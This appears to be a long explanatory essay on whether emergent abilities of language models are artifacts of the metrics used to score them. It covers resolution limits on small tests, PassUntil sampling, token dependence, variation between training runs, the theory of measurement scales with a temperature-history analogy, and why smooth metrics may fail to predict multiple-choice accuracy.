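Searching so many results can also turn up jumps by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that BIG-Bench has about a million combinations of task, metric and model family. Their own figures of at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and 10 model families multiply to roughly 90,000, but that is still enough for a few jumps to appear at random.

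For the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in the measured ability of models that process images, where they knew of no reports of emergent abilities. They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined "reconstruction ability" as the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, this share rose sharply at a certain network size.

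"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports similar jumps in networks that classify handwritten characters, when a network gets credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a harsh metric is enough to create a jump like those published for language models, but they can't show that the jumps in language models arose in the same way.

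### Resolution and the 3/n bound

Resolution is the smallest difference in performance that a test can detect. The lowest score above zero on a test with n items is 1/n, so a model can't score between 0 and 0.5 percent on a 200-item test, although its true success rate may well be in that range.

For example, the model in the first row of the earlier table gets half its tokens right and a whole answer right about 0.1 percent of the time. It would score zero on all 200 items, the same as a model that had learned nothing, with probability 0.999^200, or about 0.82.

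An evaluator who sees no successes can still put an upper limit on the success rate. If the true rate is q, the probability of failing n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. The highest rate that would produce such a result at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

For small q, the logarithm of the left side is about −nq, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This gives

q ≈ 3/n

A model that solves none of 200 items could still have a success rate of up to about 1.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. On the 120 tasks of Harvey LAB-AA, where 13 of 28 models completed no task in full, the limit would be 2.5 percent for a single attempt at each task.

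The bound also shows how large a test has to be. If a model succeeds in one of every 1,000 attempts on average, an evaluator needs about 3,000 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. At a rate of one in 100,000, the evaluator needs about 300,000 trials.

More trials help only when the problem is a low success rate. They don't help much when a model scores near chance on a multiple-choice test, because the evaluator has to detect a small improvement among many lucky guesses. With four options and 200 questions, random guessing scores 25 percent on average, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a model whose true accuracy is 27 percent would often look no better than chance.

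### Sampling until the model succeeds

Instead of writing more test items, an evaluator can ask the model the same question many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, developed a method called PassUntil that does this. The model keeps producing random answers to a question until r of them are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is

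PU = r / K

PassUntil stops after r successes, whereas a fixed number of attempts would be wasteful on easy questions and too few for hard ones. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and usually gave up after about 100,000 attempts.

The estimate is the success rate that makes the observed result most likely, but when successes are rare, it is too high on average. If the true rate is 1 percent, the average estimate is about 4.7 percent with r = 1, because an early lucky success raises the estimate a lot, and about 1.9 percent with r = 2. The bias matters less for comparing models than for finding a model's true rate, since the same bias affects all models with low success rates.

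Hu and colleagues objected to Schaeffer and colleagues' change of metric, arguing that a smooth alternative can't explain why exact match rises suddenly and that exact match is often the score people care about. PassUntil keeps the original standard of success but measures the success rate more finely, which avoids Strawson's complaint about changing the subject. A success rate of one in 100,000 is useful for forecasting, but it has no descriptive usefulness for anyone who needs working code.

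To test this value, they trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters on different mixtures of code and text. Their forecasting formula has the same form as the one for exact match:

PU ≈ exp(−c × N^(−a))

If the formula holds, a graph of log(−log PU) against log N is a straight line. The researchers fitted the formula to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the results of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. They made one forecast from the average over a whole test and another by fitting each question separately. For hard questions with too few successes to fit, they also used the loss on the correct answer.

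| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| Code generation, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Understanding dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline claim of a deviation of only 0.05 percent comes from the first row, which is the best of the four results. On the film task, which BIG-Bench's creators had described as emergent, fitting each question separately gave a forecast that was 19 percent too high, and the simpler method did better. Even the forecast that was 19 percent too high is useful for a score this close to zero. But the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasting a model 100 times larger.

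PassUntil also requires tasks where random guessing almost never works, which rules out multiple-choice tests. Even on other tasks, a small model can be right by luck. Hu and colleagues removed films with titles such as "It" because a model might produce a common word without understanding the emoji.

They then applied the method to eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model has to work out an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five tasks, performance improved faster and faster relative to the formula as the models grew, which they called accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so the curves for those tasks lacked one or two points.

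The exact-match argument doesn't explain the acceleration in these five curves, because multiplying the success rates of several steps can't produce it. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows their formula, possibly at a different speed, the success rate of the whole task either follows the formula or slows down relative to it. It slows down when the easy steps improve quickly at first and the hardest step then limits the whole task.

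They suggested that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. A formula with two mechanisms fitted the curves more closely. However, it has more adjustable constants, so it would tend to fit better anyway, and each task had only 20 questions. The researchers describe their check of the hypothesis as superficial.

### Dependence between tokens

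The derivation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that this assumption is false, but they defend using it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

Other researchers have found several ways the assumption fails. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) replaces the simple power of L with a formula that allows for correlated errors. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models.) *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same multiplication to the steps of a long task, but reports that accuracy per step varies in practice and that models may correct their own mistakes, so a wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong final answer.

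Some tokens also matter more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) divides an output into a few key tokens, which carry most of the meaning, and many easy ones. Suppose 5 tokens in a 100-token answer are key tokens with a 10 percent error rate, and the other 95 have an error rate of 0.1 percent. The whole answer is right 54 percent of the time (0.9^5 × 0.999^95). If an answer twice as long has only one more key token, it is right 44 percent of the time. The simple formula would give only 29 percent for that length, the square of 54 percent.

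Part of the derivation survives without independence. For a single question with a single acceptable string, the probability that the model writes this string is exactly

p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

where each p is the probability of the next correct token given that all the earlier ones were correct. This is just the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, and it holds however strongly the tokens depend on one another, as long as the model samples from its own probabilities. If the losses on these tokens fall smoothly, the chance of an exact match also changes smoothly, and it can still stay near zero for a long time before it rises.

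Real success rates can be somewhat higher than this product. Hu and colleagues point out that a question may have several valid solutions, and that a model can write the same solution in several ways. For example, GPT-4 can produce the text "123" from one, two or three tokens.

The simple formula produces larger errors when it is applied to an average over many questions. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of getting each token right on half the questions and a 0.5 chance on the other half. Its average is 0.7, which according to the table should give an exact match of 2.8 percent on ten-token answers. The true figure is about 17 percent, nearly all of it from the easier half. The expected number of wrong tokens is 3 whether it is calculated from the average or from each half separately, because it depends only on the average chance. A mixture of easy and hard questions therefore makes the exact-match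 curve rise earlier and more gradually than the formula predicts.

Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) includes a term for this drift, which makes long outputs less reliable. The drift affects edit distance and other metrics that give partial credit for small errors, but not exact match, because the first wrong token already reduces the score to zero.

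### Thresholds under continuous metrics

Du and colleagues challenge the fourth premise. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and repeatedly tested them on 12 datasets during training. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss rather than model size or compute.

The points for the three models fell on nearly the same curve. A small model with a loss of 2.0 answered trivia questions about as well as a larger model with the same loss. The same pattern appeared in 28 smaller models trained from scratch for the study, and mostly also in Meta's LLaMA models. Besides predicting its own future values, pretraining loss was therefore a guide to other test scores, at least for models that share the same training text and tokens.

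Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of the datasets. On the other four, they stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), C-Eval (a similar Chinese test), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (school maths problems).

A shortage of questions can't explain the flat part of the MMLU curve. The test has 14,042 questions, so the standard error of a score from random guessing is only about 0.4 percentage points.

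Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved before the threshold too, but only from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing.

For example, if the correct answer is equally often A, B, C or D, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25 percent has a score of 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, and the second scores much better only because it isn't overconfident.

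They make the same criticism of the LaMDA results. From the values on the published graph, they think Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options. If so, random guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the task with four and 0.16 on the task with five. Only the largest LaMDA model beat those scores. The smooth curves would then mostly show models getting closer to random guessing, and the ability to pick the right answer would still have appeared only in the largest model. If they are right about the scoring, this is a serious problem for the fourth premise.

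Defenders of the metric argument can point out that scores climbed gradually above the threshold, so the curve bends rather than jumping vertically. The maths problems are also weaker evidence than the exam questions because Du and colleagues scored them only by exact match, and those scores would stay near zero for a while even if the models were improving steadily.

Another reply is that a different continuous metric, such as the probability of the correct answer's text, might have improved earlier. Du and colleagues answer that this probability can rise along with that of the wrong answers, so an increase needn't mean that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

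The bend is a bigger problem for predicting scores than for the claim that they change smoothly. A researcher who had only models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen flat MMLU scores, whether measured by accuracy or by the probability of the correct option, and could not have told from either curve when the scores would start to rise. The 2.2 threshold is also hard to apply to models trained on other text.

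### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Researchers usually train one model at each size, so the graphs in this dispute can't show how much a result depends on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers hundreds of times with different random seeds, numbers that determine a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

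In one experiment, researchers trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed, with few in between.

As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of models that succeeded and the average accuracy rose more gradually. Suppose that 30 percent of training runs succeed at one size and 70 percent at the next. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 49 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7) of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like an emergent ability. The chance that both succeed is 21 percent, and the chance that only the smaller one succeeds is 9 percent.

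Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token in the answer, and the results still fell into two groups. This counts against the view that jumps are only an effect of harsh scoring. It doesn't fully support the opposite view either. The first successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had enough layers or were wide enough, but well before the size at which most runs succeeded.

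Training large models hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the researchers approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. They replaced some of the last parts of a model with random values and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most versions of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10 percent, the versions split into a group near zero and a group at 25 percent or above. Above 20 percent, all 80 scored at about chance level or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached this level at 10 percent. The smaller model's split at 10 percent also appeared in the loss on the answers, and a statistical test showed that a single cluster was very unlikely (p < 0.001).

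The versions that scored near zero had not learned to answer a multiple-choice question in the required format. The experiment therefore shows that this narrow skill can be all or nothing, but not that knowledge of law or chemistry is acquired the same way. Randomly resetting part of a trained model is also quite different from training a large model from scratch.

The results still make it harder to forecast ability from pretraining loss. Across 80 seeds, the pretraining losses formed one smooth cluster, while the losses on MMLU answers formed several. Models with nearly the same pretraining loss could therefore have very different abilities. Du and colleagues found the opposite at larger scale, where all three of their main models began to improve at about the same loss. But three training runs are too few to tell whether chance stops affecting ability in large models.

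For tasks where runs split into successes and failures, Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting both the probability that a run succeeds and the performance of a successful run. A developer that trains only one model at each size can't estimate that probability, whichever metric it uses.

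## Whether the shape of a progress curve depends on the scale chosen

Both sides of the dispute over emergent abilities use the shape of a curve as evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues take a smooth curve as a sign of steady improvement, while their critics point to curves that jump or bend. But a curve has a definite shape only if the distances between scores on its vertical axis are meaningful. If scores only rank models, a researcher can stretch one part of the axis and squeeze another, which may turn a jump into a gentle slope.

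### Types of scale

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales into four types by how much one can change the numbers without losing information about the things measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes these types, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) gives an AI example of each.

| Scale | Changes allowed | Familiar example | AI example |
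|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Swap each label for another | Blood groups | Type of neural network |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals, from 1 to 10 | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, then add a constant | Degrees Celsius | Ability score inferred from many test items |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Length in metres | Training time, energy use, number of parameters |

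On an interval scale such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, differences can be meaningfully compared, but ratios depend on the unit. Temperatures of 30 and 60 °C are 86 and 140 °F. Sixty is twice 30, but 140 is only about 1.6 times 86, so it makes no sense to call the second temperature "twice as hot". The steps from 0 to 30 °C and from 30 to 60 °C are equal on both scales, at 54 °F each. On an ordinal scale, even differences can't be meaningfully compared. A mineral with a Mohs hardness of 3 scratches one with a hardness of 2, but the numbers don't show whether the gap between them is larger than the gap between 8 and 9.

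Stevens later added absolute scales for counts and probabilities, where the values cannot be transformed. Accuracy seems to be on an absolute scale, since a model that answers 100 of 200 questions correctly has an accuracy of 50 percent, and no other number would be right. But people usually read accuracy as a measure of something else, such as skill at mathematics, and as a measure of that skill it may be only ordinal.

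### The same results on different scales

Suppose five models have accuracies of 1.8, 11.9, 50, 88.1 and 98.2 percent, and each used ten times as much training compute as the one before. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Compute (smallest model = 1) | Accuracy | Odds | Log-odds |
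|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.018 | −4 |
| 10 | 11.9% | 0.135 | −2 |
| 100 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 88.1% | 7.4 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 98.2% | 55 | 4 |

Accuracy across the five models follows an S-curve, with gains of about 10, 38, 38 and 10 percentage points. The log-odds rise in a straight line, by 2 at each step. The odds stay close to zero for the first two models and then rise sharply, with most of the gain in the last step. Depending on the scale, it is correct to say that the models improve suddenly in the middle, steadily, or faster and faster.

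Formal measures of sharpness also depend on the scale chosen. The emergence score from BIG-Bench is about 3.5 for the accuracies, 4 for the log-odds and 12 for the odds.

The horizontal axis affects the shape too. If compute were plotted on a linear axis instead of a logarithmic one, the first four models would fall in the first tenth of the graph, and the S-curve would become a steep rise followed by a long, nearly flat stretch. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei defends the logarithmic axis because developers increase model size by multiples. Google's PaLM models, for example, had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. He also replotted one of his examples on a linear axis, and the jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still visible. Choosing a horizontal axis is less troublesome than choosing a vertical one because compute is on a ratio scale, so "ten times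 the compute" means the same thing on either kind of graph.

People can also rescale ability unintentionally through their choice of questions. Suppose the questions in the example were all equally hard. A second test replaces half of them with easier questions, which raise every model's log-odds by 4, and the other half with harder ones, which lower them by 4. The five models now score about 25, 44, 50, 56 and 75 percent. The curve is now flattest in the middle, where it was steepest on the first test, although the models and the metric are the same. Someone who saw only the second test might report that progress had stalled around the third model and then recovered.

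Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most benchmark scores have no natural units, so looking for speed-ups in them or extending their trends reveals little about AI progress. Lizka, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, says the essay was not carefully vetted and reports having no real background in benchmarking or statistics, but the argument doesn't depend on specialised data.

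*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses FrontierMath as an example, describing the benchmark as 300 problems that are mostly hard for people. If a new model scores 20 percentage points higher, it has solved 60 more problems. A better training method may have improved its mathematics in general, or the model may have learned one skill that was enough to solve 60 similar problems. To find out, an evaluator has to look at which problems the model solved, and the score adds very little to that. The essay still accepts benchmarks as a rough way to rank models and to record when a model first does something.

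*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* similarly argues that measuring how fast AI is progressing, or whether progress is accelerating, requires an axis on which equal distances represent equal amounts of capability, and that ordinal data can't provide one.

### What survives rescaling

An increasing rescaling changes the numbers but keeps their order. Some claims about a progress curve hold under every such rescaling.

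Changing the vertical scale doesn't change the ranking of the models or the amount of compute at which a model first reaches a given level of performance. In the example, the third model is the first to answer half the questions correctly. That threshold is 0 on the log-odds scale instead of 50 percent, but the same model reaches it with the same compute. This is useful because a government is often more interested in when a model will reach some level than in the slope of the curve. A commenter on Schaeffer and colleagues' paper was far more worried by the claim that models will suddenly become competent hackers at some level of training compute nobody can predict than by the claim that they will do so at 10^28 FLOPs. The only difference between the claims concerns the location of a threshold, which doesn't depend on the vertical scale.

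Rescaling also preserves rises and falls. Wei points to tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then suddenly improves, and doubts that a different metric would make these curves look smooth or predictable. He is right as far as rescaling goes, since no increasing function can turn a fall into a rise. Flat stretches stay flat too, because two models with the same score will still have equal scores on any rescaled axis.

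The slope, acceleration and sharpness of a progress curve depend on the scale chosen, and so does the truth of claims such as "halfway to human level" or "the biggest improvement so far". A limited claim about sharpness still holds on any scale if it names the accuracy levels. In the example, accuracy rises from 11.9 to 88.1 percent when compute increases by a factor of 100, however the graph is drawn. But this doesn't show that the models' ability changed a lot over that range, because the data don't measure how much ability lies between those two levels.

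Changing the metric can do more than rescale the scores. In the simplified formula where every token has the same chance of being right, exact match and token edit distance are rescalings of each other, since knowing one is enough to calculate the other. This doesn't hold on a real test, where ten small models may all have an exact match of zero but make very different numbers of token errors. No rescaling of the zeros can separate those models, so edit distance adds information as well as changing the curve's shape. For models with tied scores, it is therefore a mistake to treat a smooth metric as a redrawing of the same graph, as some people who object to smooth metrics do.

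### How temperature got its degrees

Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature. Most liquids expand as they warm, but not all in the same proportions. Suppose an instrument maker fills one thermometer with mercury and another with water, marks water's freezing and boiling points on each as 0 and 100, and divides the space between into equal degrees. In a bath that reads 50 °C on a modern thermometer, the water thermometer would read only about 28 (based on the density of water and ignoring the expansion of the glass). If the bath warmed steadily, someone watching the water thermometer would conclude that the warming was speeding up. Just above freezing, this thermometer would even show a warmer bath as colder, because water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 °C.

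The physicist Ernst Mach discussed this problem in 1896. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought there was no fact about which fluid expands most uniformly until people had chosen one as the standard, because "equal differences in temperature" has no definite meaning before then. Physicists couldn't simply use their laws to pick the best fluid, because they already needed a way to measure temperature to test any law that contains it.

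Thermodynamics later supplied grounds for a choice. A heat engine takes heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and passes the rest to a cold body. In an ideal engine, the ratio between the heat taken in (Q₁) and the heat passed on (Q₂) depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies. It is the same whether the engine contains air, steam or alcohol. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, realised that this ratio could define temperature:

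T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

If an ideal engine takes in 400 joules of heat from a hot body and passes on 300 to a cold one, the temperatures of the two bodies are in the ratio 4 to 3, for example 400 and 300 kelvin. This definition of temperature does not depend on any particular fluid.

Thomson could still choose between temperature scales that were equally independent of the fluid. His first proposal, in 1848, was in effect a logarithm of the scale physicists use today and would have put absolute zero at minus infinity. The later scale was more convenient because it agreed closely with gas thermometers and kept the gas laws simple.

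Mach was partly right that the standard is a convention, but the choice was less arbitrary than his view suggests. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes the history as a series of corrections, in which people used their instruments to find regularities and then used those regularities to build better instruments. The circularity did no harm because each round improved the fit between theory and measurement. Metrologists now define the kelvin by fixing the value of a physical constant.

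### Candidates for a unit of ability

For AI, the counterpart of Thomson's result would be a regularity that takes the same form whichever benchmark someone uses. The log-odds scale is a candidate because of a model that the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for calibrating questionnaires:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

Replacing a test's questions with harder ones may lower every model's log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount, which would leave the log-odds gaps between models unchanged. For example, two models that score 11.9 and 50 percent on one set of equally hard questions might score 1.8 and 11.9 percent on a harder set. The gap would shrink from 38 percentage points to 10 but stay at 2 in log-odds. Evaluators can check whether real models follow this pattern. If so, gaps in log-odds depend less on the choice of test than gaps in accuracy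 do.

A good fit to the formula would not settle the matter. The psychologist Joel Michell, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that test designers have mostly assumed that mental abilities are quantities without seriously testing the assumption. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that models like Rasch's test it indirectly, because the data could have failed to fit them.

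But even a perfect fit leaves open what counts as an equal step. Rasch's formula is equivalent to

odds of a correct answer = A / D

where A is e raised to the power of the ability in the first formula, and D is e raised to the power of the difficulty. The two formulas make identical predictions about every answer. In the example, ability rises in a straight line according to the first and multiplies by 7.4 at each step according to the second. This is much like Thomson's choice between his two temperature scales, except that Thomson had gas laws to help him decide.

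Psychologists had the same difficulty measuring sensation. In 1860, Gustav Fechner assumed that every just-noticeable difference between two sounds or two lights was an equal step in sensation, and concluded that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. If he had assumed that each just-noticeable difference multiplies the sensation by the same factor, he would have derived a power law from the same experiments.

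Another option is to use a quantity that already has a unit. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is less critical of measures such as an AI agent's profits, how much faster people work with AI help, and the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Accuracy can also have a unit. If a firm earns five dollars for each correct answer, a rise from 50 to 60 percent is worth as much as a rise from 80 to 90 percent. A sudden rise in accuracy on the firm's own work is then a sudden rise in income, so it can't be dismissed as an artifact of the scale.

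Equal differences in income or working time may not reflect equal differences in the ability behind them. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks adds 60 minutes, and so does going from ten-hour tasks to eleven-hour tasks, but few people would call these equal improvements. Counting doublings instead is also a choice of scale.

Perrier points out that a single scale also requires a consistent order of models. If one model is better at some tasks and worse at others, there may be no general ranking for a scale to represent. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives an example in which one model solves about 40 percent of the problems in FrontierMath's three easier tiers and 20 percent of those in its hardest tier, while another solves 60 percent and 5 percent, respectively. It suggests that Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro had roughly similar results to these. Which model is better at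 mathematics then depends on how much the hardest problems should count.

### The dispute over natural metrics

People in the emergence debate have no agreed unit, so they have argued about which metrics are natural. In May 2023, Matthew Barnett posted the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a frequent topic, and a long discussion followed.

One commenter thought that an S-curve on a reasonable metric deserves to be called emergent even if rescaling makes it straight. Another replied that rescaling can also bend a straight line, so if emergence only means a curved graph, every ability can be called emergent and the claim is trivial. In the second commenter's view, emergent abilities were interesting because nobody could predict them.

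The main critic in the discussion asked which rescaling a forecaster should have picked without hindsight. People had chosen accuracy before they knew how it would change with scale, and it often corresponds to what users are rewarded for in practice. No one had designed the BIG-Bench tasks to show sudden jumps, and the researchers who published most of the early examples had not drawn particular attention to them. The smooth metrics came afterwards and varied by task, and the critic thought it was misleading to advertise them as a way to predict emergence.

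A defender of Schaeffer and colleagues answered that partial credit is an obvious idea that someone could easily have had before hearing of emergence. The defender thought people seldom grade students this way because it takes more work and because students don't report the probabilities of their answers. The defender agreed that accuracy deserves a weak preference for having come first, and considered exact match less natural than multiple-choice accuracy.

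Stanford HAI also argues for partial credit, because exact match penalises an addition that is wrong by one digit as harshly as one that is wrong by a billion digits. Wei disagrees. If someone asks a chatbot for 15 + 23, the answer should be 38. He thinks partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and of little help in testing whether the model can add, even if 37 is perhaps closer than −2.591. He also notes that researchers try to improve whatever a benchmark rewards, so it should reward the behaviour people want.

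Wei's argument supports the descriptive usefulness of exact match. A customer who needs the right total can't use a near miss, so a sharp rise in exact match is a real change for them. It doesn't show, however, that exact match is a better measure than others of how the ability developed inside the models. The critic notes that accuracy came first, but that doesn't make its percentage points equal steps in ability, just as inventing the water thermometer before the mercury one wouldn't have made its degrees equal. Timing does matter, though, because a metric chosen after seeing the results may fit them only by luck.

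Wei gives two examples where partial credit didn't smooth the curve. On a task of writing words in a phonetic alphabet, the cross-entropy loss has a large kink. On another task, several BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit all rise sharply at the same model size. So a researcher who had chosen partial credit in advance would still have seen some jumps.

### Choosing the scale before the results

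The two sides disagree about which metrics are natural, but both appeal to prediction. The defender on LessWrong predicted that progress on most benchmarks will continue to look smooth if researchers keep using edit distance and the Brier score. The critic asked what these metrics had predicted in the two and a half years since their invention. Wei wrote that a smooth metric would be very significant if it let people forecast a more important score that jumps, though he had seen no substantial evidence of this at the time. He wrote that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, while no one could predict certain other behaviours even from models with half the compute.

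A rescaling is credible only if a researcher fixes it in advance and it then predicts the results of new models. Straightening a curve afterwards proves nothing, because any set of rising scores can be rescaled to form a straight line. For the five models in the example, a researcher could replace the accuracies with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The line would be perfectly straight, but nobody could use it to work out what accuracy a sixth model with a score of 6 should have.

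When researchers choose a scale in advance, it becomes part of a hypothesis that can fail. Suppose only the two smallest models exist, with accuracies of 1.8 and 11.9 percent. A straight line through the accuracies forecasts 22 percent for the third model, while a straight line through the log-odds forecasts 50 percent. A straight line through the logarithms of the accuracies forecasts 79 percent for the third model and an impossible 500 percent or more for the fourth. All three scales rank the two existing models in the same order and describe them equally well, but their forecasts differ. A result of 50 percent would favour log-odds, and a few more correct forecasts on other tasks would give evaluators a reason to prefer it that doesn't depend on which metric seems natural. Hu and colleagues ran this kind of test when they made forecasts for their largest model, though over a small step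 in size.

The size of a forecast's error also depends on the scale, so researchers need to be careful about how they score forecasts. A forecast of 50 percent when the truth is 60 percent and a forecast of 88.1 percent when the truth is 98.2 percent are both wrong by roughly 10 percentage points, but in log-odds the errors are 0.4 and 2. One way to avoid this problem is to forecast the compute at which models will cross a threshold. In the example, the line through the accuracies would reach 50 percent at about 59,000 times the compute of the smallest model, while the true figure is 100 times. The forecast is too high by a factor of about 590, whichever vertical scale is used for scoring.

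## Why a smooth metric can fail to predict the score people use

A metric can improve smoothly with scale and still poorly predict accuracy or any other score people care about. Smoothness describes how the metric's values change from one model to the next. An evaluator can forecast accuracy from those values only if each one also corresponds to roughly one level of accuracy. That correspondence can fail because wrong answers gain probability along with right ones, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others, or because two models with the same loss have learned different things.

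### Wrong answers that gain probability

On many multiple-choice tests, the model never writes an answer. The testing software reads off the probability that the model gives to the text of each option, and counts the most probable option as the model's choice. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who had argued in 2023 that harsh metrics create apparent jumps, later joined six other researchers to find out why scores on these tests are so hard to forecast. As Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, software calculates accuracy on a question in four steps:

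1. Find the log-probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write.
2. Convert this into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. Score 1 if the correct option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

The Brier score also uses the shares from step 3. The first two steps involve only the correct option, while the last two also depend on the wrong options.

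Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.20, the strongest wrong option 0.15, and two other options 0.05 each. The remaining 0.55 goes to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives the correct option 0.30, the strongest wrong option 0.35, and the other two 0.05 each.

| Score for the question | Better if | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct option | higher | −1.61 | −1.20 |
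| Probability of the correct option | higher | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Share among the listed options | higher | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | lower | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy | higher | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is better by the first two measures and worse by the other three. It has improved in that it is much more likely to write one of the listed options (75 percent instead of 45), but the probability of the strongest wrong option has risen more than that of the right one.

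Even the correct option's share doesn't always determine whether the model gets the question right. With four options, a share above 50 percent guarantees a correct answer and a share below 25 percent guarantees a wrong one. In between, the result depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong options. If the correct option has 40 percent, for example, the model is right when the other three have 20 percent each but wrong when one of them has the whole 60 percent.

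Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this matters using five families of openly available models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between training compute and score across the models in a family, including versions saved partway through training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. Converting the log-probability to a probability made no difference because it doesn't change the ranking. When the score was the correct option's share, only about 40 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. The result was similar for the Brier score and worse for accuracy. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

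Some of the last drop occurs because accuracy on a single question takes only two values. If only the largest of eight models answers a question correctly, accuracy never falls as compute rises, but the rank correlation between the two is only about 0.58. This can't explain the drop from 90 to 40 percent, because the share is as continuous as the probability.

A continuous metric doesn't necessarily make a benchmark predictable. The Brier score is continuous and smoothed out jumps in the 2023 paper, but it doesn't restore the correlation with compute that disappears once the calculation includes the wrong options.

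Averaging over many questions is of limited help, because models with the same average probabilities can have different accuracy. Suppose two models each give the correct option a probability of 0.35 on two questions. The first gives the strongest wrong option 0.30 both times, so it scores 100 percent. The second gives it 0.10 on one question and 0.50 on the other, so it scores 50 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on each question separately. They found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as compute grows, so there may be a trend to fit. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They also looked only at score changes across whole model families and did not test any forecasts on held-out models.

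Their models are now small and old, but the calculation is still in use. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) defines a benchmark's loss using only the correct option, but its accuracy by comparing all the options after adjusting each for its length. This adjustment can change which option is picked. Suppose the correct option has 20 characters and a log-probability of −10, while a wrong option has 5 characters and a log-probability of −4. The wrong option is more probable, but the correct one has the higher log-probability per character (−0.5 against −0.8). The loss on the correct option is the same whichever rule the evaluator uses to pick the answer.

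Wei and colleagues had already published a graph of right and wrong answers improving together. They plotted the average log-probabilities of both for Google's LaMDA models on three multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. In models trained with up to about 10^22 FLOPs, accuracy stayed near chance while both averages rose. At a larger scale the two lines separated, and accuracy rose substantially over the same range. (One of the tasks had only 32 questions, so its lines are noisy.)

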